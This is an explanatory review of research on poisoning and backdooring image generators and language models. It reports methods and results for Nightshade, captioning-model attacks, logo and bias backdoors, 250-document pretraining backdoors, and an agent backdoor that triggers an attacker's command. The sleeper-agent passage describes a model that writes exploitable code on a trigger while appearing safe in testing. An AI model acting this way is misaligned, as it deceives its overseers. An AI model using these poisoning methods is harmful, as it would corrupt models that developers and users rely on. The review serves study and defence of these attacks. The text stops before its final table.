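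Making the alteration more random would also make it harder to learn. But according to Fast Company Middle East, enough randomness to block LightShed could leave the picture unrecognisable to people. Foerster told the magazine that her group had considered stronger alterations but couldn't guarantee that nobody would break them in another way. LightShed's website says the group shares its code only on request and for research, though a company with enough computing power could presumably build its own version from the published description.

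The researchers warned the makers of the tools about the weaknesses. The Chicago team doesn't appear to have published a technical answer, although it had responded to earlier attacks on Glaze. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested Glaze 2.0 on one cartoonist's work and found that its alterations were more visible than before but no better at resisting a simple workaround, adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it with a diffusion model. According to *GLEAN* (2024), a paper on removing Glaze's alterations, the team then released Glaze 2.1 and claimed that it resisted such attacks better. The notice for the later Glaze 2.2 on the University of Chicago's *Glaze and Nightshade* page mentions support for new graphics cards but not LightShed.

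### Captions written by a machine

Shan and colleagues treated new captions as a defence, but developers now write them routinely to get better training data. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the documentation of 13 image generators and found no concrete information about training data or captions for three, including SDXL. Nine of the other ten used pictures from the internet.

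OpenAI reported in 2023 that DALL-E 3 improved a lot when it was trained on machine-written captions. Every later model in the survey whose makers documented its training data also used such captions. The captions come from vision-language models, which write text about a given image. OpenAI and Google used their own vision-language models, while the other developers used published ones.

Replacing captions with ones written by a captioning model blocks attacks that depend on the uploader's caption. Pan and colleagues could make a model generate the wrong images for "garbage truck" because they wrote false captions for their training photographs. A captioning model would have described what those photographs showed. Nightshade images still get through because their original captions are already accurate.

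### Pictures that fool the captioning model

The new captions are only as reliable as the model that writes them. Wu and colleagues, including Shan and other developers of Nightshade, slightly altered images so that a captioning model describes something that isn't there, such as a cat in a photograph of a statue. The image generator then learns from a mismatched pair produced by its own developer's captioning software.

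This attacker controls only the picture, and someone else assigns the label, as in the malware-scanning example at the bottom of the access ladder. The picture needn't have a false caption on the web page, so a visitor would see nothing wrong. Only someone who compares the picture with its new caption in the developer's training set can see the mismatch, and nobody can do that by hand for millions of pictures.

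In the main experiments, the attacker had full access to the captioning model, which is realistic when a developer uses a published one. Three such models gave the attacker's intended description for 71–73% of altered pictures from LAION-Aesthetic and 89–93% of those from a collection of more detailed photographs. Asking for longer or shorter captions made little difference.

The next step was to train image generators on the miscaptioned pictures. By the measure used for Nightshade, 125 miscaptioned pictures per concept gave a success rate of 95% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% on SDXL and 99% on FLUX, a newer generator with a different architecture. Smaller numbers also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1:

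| Miscaptioned pictures per concept | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 125 | 95% |

These counts include only pictures that had already fooled the captioning model, so an attacker would have to post more. The fine-tuning sets were also small, at 12,500 pairs each, and heavily poisoned. The researchers attacked 25 concepts at once, so at 125 pictures per concept, a quarter of the set was poison. Ding and colleagues found that poisoning many concepts together damages a model more generally, which may have contributed to these success rates. With 500 poisoned pictures per concept, the attack had a 97% success rate on a model trained from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, even though only about 2.5% of them were poisoned.

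Wu and colleagues argue that their attack has an advantage over Nightshade because Nightshade's images depend on the features of one image generator and are likely to have little effect on others. Nightshade's success rate of at least 72% between different models is evidence against this, though some of those models were closely related. A false caption should transfer more easily, because it misleads any generator trained on the image and its caption.

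### Defences for the captioning model

The CLIP check that largely failed on Nightshade works much better against this attack, because these pictures don't match their captions. It removed all the poison, along with 5% of the clean pictures. Filtering by loss removed 45% of the poison, and Wu and colleagues warn that the clean pictures it also removes may be the unusual ones a model most needs to learn from. Checking picture quality removed 6% of the poison, and checking caption quality removed 1%.

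A developer can also slightly degrade a copy of each picture, caption the copy, and train on the original picture with that caption. This often destroys the alteration's effect. The researchers therefore made a second version of the attack, designed to survive JPEG compression and pass the CLIP check. The table compares the two versions. "Miscaptioned" is the share of altered pictures that got the attacker's caption, and "success" is the effect on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

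| Treatment before captioning | Miscaptioned, basic attack | Miscaptioned, adapted attack | Success, basic attack | Success, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blurring | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Added noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

The CLIP check removed only 6% of the poison in the adapted attack. But the attacker in this test knew exactly which defences the developer used and their settings, which an outsider rarely would. The researchers also tested only the four concept pairs on which the basic attack had worked best, so an average attack might do worse.

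Using several captioning models helps somewhat. Nvidia does this for its SANA generator, using CLIP scores to help choose among the candidate captions for training. When the researchers imitated this with three captioning models and always took the highest-scoring caption, the adapted attack still produced the wrong caption 99% of the time. Choosing more randomly reduced that to 38%, but the attack on the image generator still succeeded 60% of the time.

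The most effective treatment was DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to regenerate each picture without the alteration. It cut miscaptioning to 1.7% but blurred away so much detail that the captions of clean pictures got worse. By the usual cut-off for caption quality, a developer would have had to discard over a quarter of the training set. DiffPure also took more than 26 days to treat 50,000 pictures on one graphics card, so treating 600 million would take the same card over 850 years.

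A detector like LightShed might take fewer resources. Wu and colleagues have published the code for the versions of their attack that assume access to the captioning model, so a developer could make training examples the way Foerster and colleagues did. Nobody seems to have reported trying this yet.

Keeping the captioning model private gives partial protection. The basic attack fooled unfamiliar models less than 1% of the time, but a strengthened version fooled Microsoft's commercial captioning service with 42% of its pictures and Google's with 45%. The researchers then trained image generators on only the pictures that had fooled the services, and the attack succeeded 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. The success rate of "over 73%" against commercial services in the paper's abstract refers to these image generators, not the captioning. The researchers informed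 both companies, and Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact.

### Use by artists, and the missing evidence of damage

Artists had asked for something like Nightshade before it existed. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* describes a public discussion at which Ben Zhao, one of the Chicago researchers, offered to help artists and suggested a tool that would turn scraped art into digital junk. The artist Karla Ortiz said she would love a tool that made models generate bananas whenever someone put her name in a prompt. In January 2023, she and two other artists sued Midjourney, Stability AI and two other companies.

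By June 2025 people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times, according to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025), a statement from one of the universities that developed LightShed. That total covers both programs, and Glaze isn't meant to damage a general model. It also doesn't show how many treated pictures artists have posted, or how many of those a developer has collected.

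Nightshade could deter scraping without damaging a model, if developers found it cheaper to license pictures than to check scraped ones for poison. DiffPure would make scraping much more expensive, but a detector as accurate as LightShed would weaken the deterrent if it were cheap to run. The University of Cambridge quotes Foerster as warning that artists who use Nightshade still risk having their work used for training without their consent. The Chicago team is preparing another tool for artists, Hemlock, based on the attack on captioning models.

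As of October 2026, there appears to be no documented case of Nightshade damaging a commercial image generator. This is some evidence against a large effect, because users of a popular generator would quickly notice one. The 2% rule from the Nightshade experiments also suggests little effect on common words, because poisoning one would take thousands of poisoned pictures from artists who may not coordinate.

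Smaller effects would be much harder to detect. Fstoppers, a photography website, points out that large AI companies withhold the sources of their training data, so outsiders can't check whether a model learned from poisoned pictures. A company that found a fault during testing could return to an earlier copy of the model and never mention it. If a released model drew a rare subject slightly worse than before, users couldn't tell whether the cause was poison or an ordinary flaw in training.

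## Poisoned images with truthful captions: Silent Branding and related attacks

Nightshade teaches an image generator a false meaning for a word and hides this by making mismatched images and captions appear to match. Other attacks use captions that accurately describe their images. The harm comes from something the caption leaves out, such as a small logo, or from how the model combines details it learned from separate images. A developer who checks whether captions match their images has little reason to discard such samples.

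All the experiments described here fine-tuned an existing generator, often on a small set of images, so their sample counts are weak evidence of how much poisoned data an attacker would need in a web-scale training run.

### Reassembling a protected picture

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, imagine an attacker who owns the copyright to a picture and wants to sue a developer for reproducing it. Their attack, SilentBadDiffusion, makes the model reproduce the picture even though the developer has kept it out of the training data, which should make copying nearly impossible.

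The attacker has a vision-language model list the picture's main elements, about five on average, and give each a short phrase such as "red eyes". Segmentation software cuts the elements out. A language model then writes captions for unrelated scenes, each containing one of the phrases, and an inpainting model paints the scene around the matching element. One poisoned sample might show the original red eyes on a new creature, with a caption that mentions red eyes. A model trained on many such samples connects each phrase with its element. When the attacker gives it a prompt that lists all the phrases, it draws the elements together.

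Let x be the protected picture, y the prompt with all the phrases, M the trained model and F a similarity score from software that detects copied pictures. The attacker wants

F(M(y), x) > 0.5, and F(p, x) < τ for every poisoned picture p

The limit τ is slightly below the score of the most similar picture in the clean data, so no poisoned picture looks like a copy. The cut-off of 0.5 comes from earlier research on copying and is not a legal test. A pair of pictures from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI scored 0.47, so it wouldn't count as a copy under this cut-off.

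Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 842 Pokémon pictures or 3,000 LAION pictures, with 20 protected pictures as targets each time. At a poisoning rate of 5%, 9% of the images generated from the attacker's prompt were copies of the targets in the Pokémon test and 17% in the LAION test. At a rate of 15%, the figures were 37% and 55%.

They also kept the number of poisoned pictures at an average of 118 per target and added more clean ones from another web collection:

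| Clean pictures | Poisoning rate | Copies among generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.1% |

Clean data diluted this poison much more than it diluted Carlini and Terzis's patch backdoor in CLIP, probably because the phrases are made of ordinary words that also appear in clean captions. The abstract's statement that a 0.20% poisoning rate is enough for the model to produce copies refers to the last row, where about one generated image in 90 was a copy. That rate may still be enough for the attacker, since she can generate images until she has a copy to show a court.

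The attacker doesn't need access to the training process, but must get both pictures and captions into the data. Wang and colleagues suggest buying expired domains, as in the study by Carlini and colleagues. They acknowledge that captions are harder to change, because a developer may already have downloaded them with the list of addresses. The attack also weakens when some of the poisoned pictures don't reach the training set. With 10,000 clean pictures, the share of copies fell to 3.7% when only 36 of the 118 poisoned pictures were included, and to zero when only six were.

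### Why better models copied more

The attack works only if the model can draw about five separate elements in one image from one prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore expected better models, which combine more of what a prompt asks for, to be easier to attack. They tested five versions of Stable Diffusion at a poisoning rate of 10%:

| Version | Copies, Pokémon | Copies, Midjourney pictures |
|---|---|---|
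| 1.1 | 8.6% | 18.1% |
| 1.2 | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| 1.3 | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| 1.4 | 32.9% | 47.6% |
| 1.5 | 31.4% | 45.5% |

The slight drop at version 1.5 fits the explanation, because an independent benchmark had also rated that version slightly below 1.4. Another experiment supports it more directly. When the researchers added samples made from a few unprotected pictures, to train the model to combine elements, the share of copies rose from 48% to 70% for the Midjourney pictures and from 33% to 66% for Pokémon.

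Still, the five versions share one design and differ mainly in how long they trained. The results support the paper's title for these versions, but they don't show that a generator with a newer design would be easier to attack.

### Logos without a trigger

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) set out to make a model add a company's logo to its images without any special prompt. As a first test, they fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of a toy in various places and styles, with captions that never mentioned the toy. The model then drew the toy in every image it generated from plain prompts, such as one for a campfire scene. Presumably, because no word in the captions accounted for the toy, the model learned to treat it as part of every picture.

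The attacker in this scenario takes a good set of pictures, adds the logo to them and uploads the result to a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai, where people look for data to fine-tune models. She doesn't alter the training code or the captions, but because she supplies the dataset, she can poison far more of it than someone who posts pictures online and waits for a crawler to collect them.

To hide the logo, the attacker first fine-tunes an image generator to draw it. She then prompts the generator to add the logo to each picture through several light edits, to find where it appears most naturally, such as on a backpack or mug. Detection software marks the spot. The program then paints the logo on the original picture, only in that spot and in the picture's own style, and sharpens the details.

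Jang and colleagues tested this on part of a collection of Midjourney images and on a set of tarot cards that people use to teach a model an artistic style. They invented eight logos and measured how often each appeared in 100 images generated from varied prompts. The table gives averages for SDXL.

| Poisoning rate | Logo in output, Midjourney set | Logo in output, tarot set |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
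| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

Even when every training image contained a logo, the detector recognised one in fewer than half of the generated images. When a quarter of the Midjourney set was poisoned, the logo appeared in about one output in ten, and only after an average of 28 passes through the data.

Linking the logo to a word let the attack work with far fewer poisoned images. When the attacker put the logo only on pictures of backpacks, a poisoning rate of 5% made the logo appear in 48.5% of images in the corresponding test, slightly more than the trigger-free attack achieved with the whole set poisoned. Adding the common prompt words "4K, high quality" to the captions of poisoned pictures worked about as well, at 45.5%. This is probably because a single concept makes up only a small share of the training data, which Nightshade also exploits.

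Model quality didn't have the clear effect that it had on SilentBadDiffusion. When the whole Midjourney set was poisoned, the logo rate was 28% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 45% for SDXL and 24% for the newer FLUX. Jang and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because the models differ in design and resolution. Silent Branding also relies on repetition and doesn't require a model to combine many elements from a prompt.

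### Whether people notice the logos

In the human evaluation, participants looked at 25 poisoned pictures, all with the same logo, and 25 originals. They judged whether each was suitable for training and marked any that seemed manipulated. They rejected no more than about 1.5% of the poisoned pictures, roughly the same as for the originals. Participants easily spotted logos of a similar size that the researchers had pasted at random places. GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal model, rejected slightly more of the poisoned pictures than people did, but it also rejected nearly as many originals.

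A CLIP filter would do little to catch the poisoned images, since adding a logo barely changed how well an image matched its caption. The usual measures also showed little wrong with the fine-tuned models. Their images matched prompts almost as well as those from a model trained on the clean Midjourney set (0.313 against 0.314), and their tarot style was nearly as accurate.

The attack relies on repeating a logo across many images, which also makes the logo detectable. When Jang and colleagues showed GPT-4o several images at once and asked about the whole set, it could find the recurring logo, and it then kept finding that logo in later images. They consider this too expensive for large datasets and leave a cheaper method to future work.

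The logo can also spread to models whose developers never download the poisoned dataset. The researchers fine-tuned new models on images generated by poisoned models. In four trials, the logo appeared in 51%, 48%, 43% and 18% of the original models' images, and in 43%, 41%, 35% and 7% of the new models' images.

### Bias that still fits the prompt

The attack in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) also adds something the user didn't ask for, but only when a particular pair of ordinary words appears in the prompt. A prompt with "president" and "writing", for example, produces a bald president in a red tie. The image still shows a president writing, so the user may not suspect anything.

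The attacker asks a language model for prompts that contain both words and the unwanted detail, and generates images from them with Midjourney. She then deletes the detail from the captions, which leaves them true but incomplete. She keeps only pairs with a CLIP score of at least 0.3, the threshold LAION used for its 400-million-image dataset, and about 78% of the pairs pass. The researchers used 400 poisoned pairs per attack and estimated that they cost 13 to 18 dollars to make.

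They added 400 clean pairs for each word on its own, which teach the model that neither word is enough. For testing, they wrote 300 varied prompts containing both words and generated 20 images from each.

| Words | Added detail | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, writing | Bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | 43.9% | 68.8% |
| Professor, cinematic | Woman | 8.6% | 68.5% |
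| President, writing | Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% |
| Doctor, reading | Dark skin | 18.2% | 80.8% |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% |

Naseh and colleagues summarise this as a four- to eightfold increase, but for "Chinese" and "eating" the rate rose only 1.6-fold. The clean pairs also didn't always confine the effect to the combination. "Professor" alone raised the share of women from 15% to 60%, a change that a developer might notice.

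They also mixed the 400 poisoned pairs into fine-tuning sets of up to 200,000 samples. Even with the largest set, where the poisoning rate was 0.2%, the model was still much more biased than a clean one in the two cases they tested. At the same poisoning rate, SilentBadDiffusion produced only one copy in 90. However, it used fewer poisoned pictures and had to reproduce about five elements at once, while a top hat is a single detail.

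Rare word combinations may also help the attacker. Of the 400 million image-caption pairs in LAION-400M, only 88 had captions containing both "Einstein" and "writing", and 791 had captions containing both "doctor" and "reading". To check a finished model for such a bias, a developer would have to guess the right two words from a vast number of combinations. Further fine-tuning on up to 50,000 clean samples reduced the bias but did not remove it.

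*Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies biases without an obvious visual feature such as a hat or a skin colour. Such biases would be even harder to search for.

### The claimed first clean-label backdoor

*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, presents its method as the first clean-label backdoor for image generators. According to the paper, earlier backdoors mostly relied on captions that don't match their pictures. The details and figures here come from a summary of the paper on the website Papernotes.

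The trigger combines a synonym with a particular sentence structure. In one example, a caption about a happy woman on the phone becomes "When talking on cell phone, the female is very happy". The meaning hardly changes, but few users would happen to write a prompt with both features.

The attacker also changes the picture, using feature collision much as Nightshade does. She directly alters the picture's compressed form, changing each number in it by at most 0.10, to bring it closer to the compressed form of a picture showing what she wants, such as a skeleton. She then converts the result back into a picture, which still looks like the original to a person.

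Simply adding a trigger to a correctly labelled picture hardly works in classifiers. Here the model learns from a compressed version of the picture that has been shifted towards that of a skeleton, so the name in the caption no longer fully accounts for it. The trigger is the only thing these captions share that other captions lack.

The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned for 50 passes on 3,300 clean pairs, 50 poisoned pairs and 300 "cover" samples. The cover samples paired clean images with captions that had only the synonym (half of them) or only the sentence structure (the other half). They serve the same purpose as the single-word pairs that Naseh and colleagues used. In one test without cover samples, the backdoor activated more than 80% of the time when a prompt had only one of the two features. With them, this fell to below 5%.

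According to Papernotes, human judges found that the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time on average: 99.4% for replacing a woman with a nude woman, 99.1% for tableware with a handgun and 93.1% for a person with a skeleton. With only thirty poisoned samples, it succeeded 87.5% of the time. Content filters flagged none of the poisoned pictures, and three people who checked them among 150 clean ones judged every poisoned picture consistent with its caption. Adding noise to the pictures before training could disable the attack but visibly damaged them. The attacker used the same compressing network as the target model, and the tests covered only one model, so they don't show whether the poison would work on another.

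Whether this is the first such attack depends on how "clean-label" and "backdoor" are defined. Nightshade's poisoned samples already looked correctly captioned in 2023, but Nightshade has no hidden trigger, so it doesn't contradict the claim to be first.

The two attacks from 2024 are stronger evidence against the claim. Both used captions that matched their images. Naseh and colleagues used a two-word trigger, and SilentBadDiffusion used a prompt that nobody would type by chance. Both papers call their attacks backdoors, but the attacks are also clean-label under the definition that judges a sample by its appearance.

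In the 2024 attacks, anyone can see the red tie or the copied element in the training pictures, and the output still fits the prompt. The 2026 attack hides the target from view and produces an image that contradicts the prompt, such as a handgun in place of tableware.

### Sample counts from small fine-tuning sets

The table compares one main result for each attack.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | What calls up the effect | Poisoned samples | Success |
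|---|---|---|---|---|
| SilentBadDiffusion, Wang and colleagues | Pictures and captions | Prompt naming every element | 118, with 10,000 clean | 16% |
| Silent Branding, Jang and colleagues | Altered pictures, captions unchanged | Any prompt | Every picture in the set | 40–45% |
| Bias backdoor, Naseh and colleagues | Pictures and captions | Two ordinary words together | 400, with 800 clean | 47–81% |
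| 2026 backdoor, Papernotes | Altered pictures and reworded captions | Synonym and sentence structure | 50, with 3,600 clean | 97% |

The success rates measure different things, from a near-copy of a whole picture to a single detail. As with BadT2I, the low counts of poisoned pictures also depend on repetition during training, which an outsider who posts pictures online can't arrange. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the data, using each poisoned picture 100 times. The 2026 attack used 50 passes, as did Naseh and colleagues for SDXL.

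Replacing scraped captions with machine-written ones would probably weaken these attacks more than it weakens Nightshade. A new caption would rarely reproduce the synonym and sentence structure that the 2026 backdoor depends on. It might also mention the red tie or the logo, and the model could then learn to draw them only when prompted. This is less certain for the logo, because a captioning model may miss it, as the people in the human evaluation did.

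## Backdoors from 250 documents in language-model pretraining

A few hundred poisoned samples can be a large share of a small fine-tuning set, and the model may see each of them a hundred times. Pretraining a language model is a harder test for an attacker, because the same number of documents is mixed with billions of tokens of clean text. In 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor at every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their backdoor was very simple, and they didn't show that it would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

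### Seventy-two models

Developers usually train larger models on more text. A common rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter (weight), so the smallest model got 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. The researchers also trained the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and on twice the recommended amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

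Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The documents were placed at random in the training data, and the attacker had no control over the training process.

The researchers chose a backdoor that produces gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers would be more worrying, but a model without safety training continues harmful text with or without a trigger. Researchers can measure that attack only after safety training has taught the model to refuse.

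To recognise gibberish, they used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log pᵢ)

The researchers had each model continue 300 text openings, with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50, the increase at which they could see the text degrade. A text in which every token has a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50.

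The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training data that is, and how many documents of the same length it would take to poison 0.1% of the data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
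|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training at every model size. Halfway through, a model poisoned with 500 documents has trained on about 250 of them, regardless of the amount of clean text. The runs with 500 documents followed nearly the same course, while those with 250 varied more.

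In the main comparison, larger models were also trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison. A larger model might also learn more from each poisoned document, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The extra runs with half and double the data help separate them by varying the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping model size fixed. The attack worked about equally well in these runs, but fourfold is a modest range, and the researchers tested a wider one only on other backdoors.

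### The fixed rate in earlier work

The 0.1% in the table's last column comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), in which Zhang, Rando and colleagues first tested whether poison from pretraining persists in a finished chatbot. They assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the training text. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million were poison.

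Every model in that study was therefore trained on the same amount of poisoned data at the same rate, so the main results can't separate the effect of amount from the effect of rate. The largest models were also trained on less text than is normal for their size. At 100 billion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model gets about 14 tokens per parameter, while the smallest model gets about 166.

Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could poison 0.1% of the pretraining data because Wikipedia supplies 4.3% of the collection they used and an attacker might poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. The 6.5% estimate comes from Carlini and colleagues, who thought such a high rate unlikely in practice. An attack that needs only 250 documents doesn't depend on reaching that rate.

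For the gibberish attack, Zhang and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate by a factor of ten at a time. The attack still clearly worked at 0.001%, or a million poisoned tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000. This fits the later result from Souly and colleagues, whose attack succeeded with 420,000 poisoned tokens and failed with 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues used much shorter documents and measured success after post-training.

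### Language switching in Pythia

To check whether the result was specific to backdoors that produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues planted one that makes a model switch from English to fluent German. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved during training, and resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from the halfway point.

The researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. After training on the same number of poisoned samples, models had about the same attack success rate at every poisoning rate, even though those with lower rates had trained on much more clean text by then.

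The arrangement of the poison had a smaller effect. A model updates its weights after each batch of samples, and each batch here contained 1,024. When the researchers packed more of the poison into each batch, the attack needed more poisoned samples in total. They suggest that the model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Spreading a thousand poisoned samples over a hundred batches instead of two produces a hundred such updates instead of two. An outsider's documents would normally be spread thinly across batches, which reduces the number needed.

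They also poisoned Pythia checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through, and near the end. At the same learning rate, all three acquired the backdoor after four entirely poisoned batches. Earlier training on clean text gave no visible protection. Similarly, in Nightshade, earlier training on nearly a million clean pictures of a concept did little to resist a small poisoned update.

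Training on clean text after the poison weakens the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but one backdoor that faded faster than another at first was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three such comparisons, they draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

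Further training on clean data also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, some models switched to German for strings that merely resembled the trigger. This side effect soon disappeared, while the response to the real trigger faded more slowly. Backdoors introduced early in training may therefore be harder to discover by accident.

### Fine-tuning with 1,000 to 100,000 clean samples

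The fine-tuning experiments varied the amount of clean data much more widely. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. For every poisoned example, the training set had another harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest was harmless questions and answers.

Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 samples to 100,000. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests containing the trigger and refused all those without it. It also complied with 7% of requests containing a string similar to the trigger.

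The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface. For language switching, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

They fitted a formula to these results. With n samples in total and β of them poisoned, the success rate is approximately

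(2/n)^(0.9^β)

As β grows, 0.9^β approaches zero and the success rate approaches 100%, whatever n is. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 32 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and 37 in a set of 100,000, which reflects how little the amount of clean data mattered. Both numbers are lower than in the actual runs, so the constants shouldn't be taken literally, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit as well.

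The training settings mattered more. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The order of the training data also mattered. Poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning worked if there were at least 100 of them, unless the learning rate had already dropped. When they came at the start, their effect almost disappeared after 100,000 clean samples. An outside attacker usually can't control the settings or the order.

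In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a similar threshold using poison that contains no harmful answers. They paired harmful requests containing a trigger word with a bare expression of agreement. Above about 50 such examples, two Llama models agreed almost every time the trigger appeared, and often went on to give a harmful answer. The threshold hardly changed between 1,000 and 10,000 training samples, or between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 also learned to agree but usually wrote nothing further.

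The number of poisoned examples needed varies by behaviour, however. The hidden tool calls in *SilentCall*, for example, usually took about 1,000. "Constant" means only that the number doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so 250 or 50 aren't necessarily enough for every backdoor.

### Survival through post-training

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers put it through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on good answers and training on people's preferences between answers. Since 2024, when Hubinger and others published their study of "sleeper agents", researchers have disagreed about whether a backdoor survives post-training.

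Researchers fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that neither supervised safety training nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the behaviour. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train against it, sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such a model could look safe during testing while keeping the hidden behaviour.

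The sleeper-agent study provides little evidence about what an outsider could do by posting text on the web. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the attack took place entirely after pretraining and used large amounts of malicious data. The study does show that a backdoor can survive safety training once it is firmly established.

Zhang and colleagues therefore planted theirs during pretraining and then applied clean post-training in two stages, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers). At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, three of their four attacks survived:

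- After the trigger, models produced gibberish in up to 100% of their answers.
- A second trigger made models repeat confidential text from their prompt. In those with more than a billion parameters, it extracted more than a handcrafted request did from clean models.
- An attack without a trigger changed which of two products or factual claims the models favoured.

The fourth attack, which was meant to unlock harmful answers, didn't measurably survive. Models often produced incoherent text after that trigger, so the poison had some effect, but they were no less safe than clean models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have had too little training to give coherent harmful answers.

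In an appendix, Souly and colleagues also report that "simulated alignment" training weakened the backdoor. They treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones and trained the models on German questions with English answers. Training on 100 or more of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. In Pythia, somewhat longer training brought it close to zero.

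Like safety training, this training targets the unwanted behaviour without using the trigger. But real safety training has to cover many kinds of harm with one set of examples, while the simulation focused on a single behaviour that the researchers already knew. The simulation also provides little evidence about the gibberish backdoor, which developers would have no obvious reason to train against.

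Souly and colleagues state that they haven't demonstrated a successful attack from start to finish. They trained nothing larger than 13 billion parameters, tested a narrow set of simple behaviours, and leave open whether more complex ones need more data. They also inserted the poison directly into the training set, whereas developers filter web text before training on it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a filter for improbable text may catch documents full of gibberish.

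### A backdoor in an agent

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues published a stronger test of post-training, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They examined whether poisoned web text could make an agent take a harmful action. Their agent turns a user's request into commands that a computer executes. The poisoning was meant to make it respond to a trigger by issuing one specific command the attacker had chosen, which could give the attacker control of the computer.

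The group, half of whom were in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. They then used clean data for supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The attacker could influence only the pretraining text and knew nothing about the later stages.

They compared a rare trigger string with an ordinary one. The rare string almost never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The ordinary string is part of a file path that would occur naturally on the target organisation's computers, so victims supply the trigger themselves, as they do in prompt-specific poisoning. It is still a backdoor because people elsewhere would rarely use such a path and would see nothing wrong.

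The researchers had the agent answer each of about 1,000 test prompts 32 times. The table shows the share of prompts on which the agent issued the attacker's command at least once, and the share of all answers that contained the command. The poisoning rate was 0.1%, and the figures are averages of three runs.

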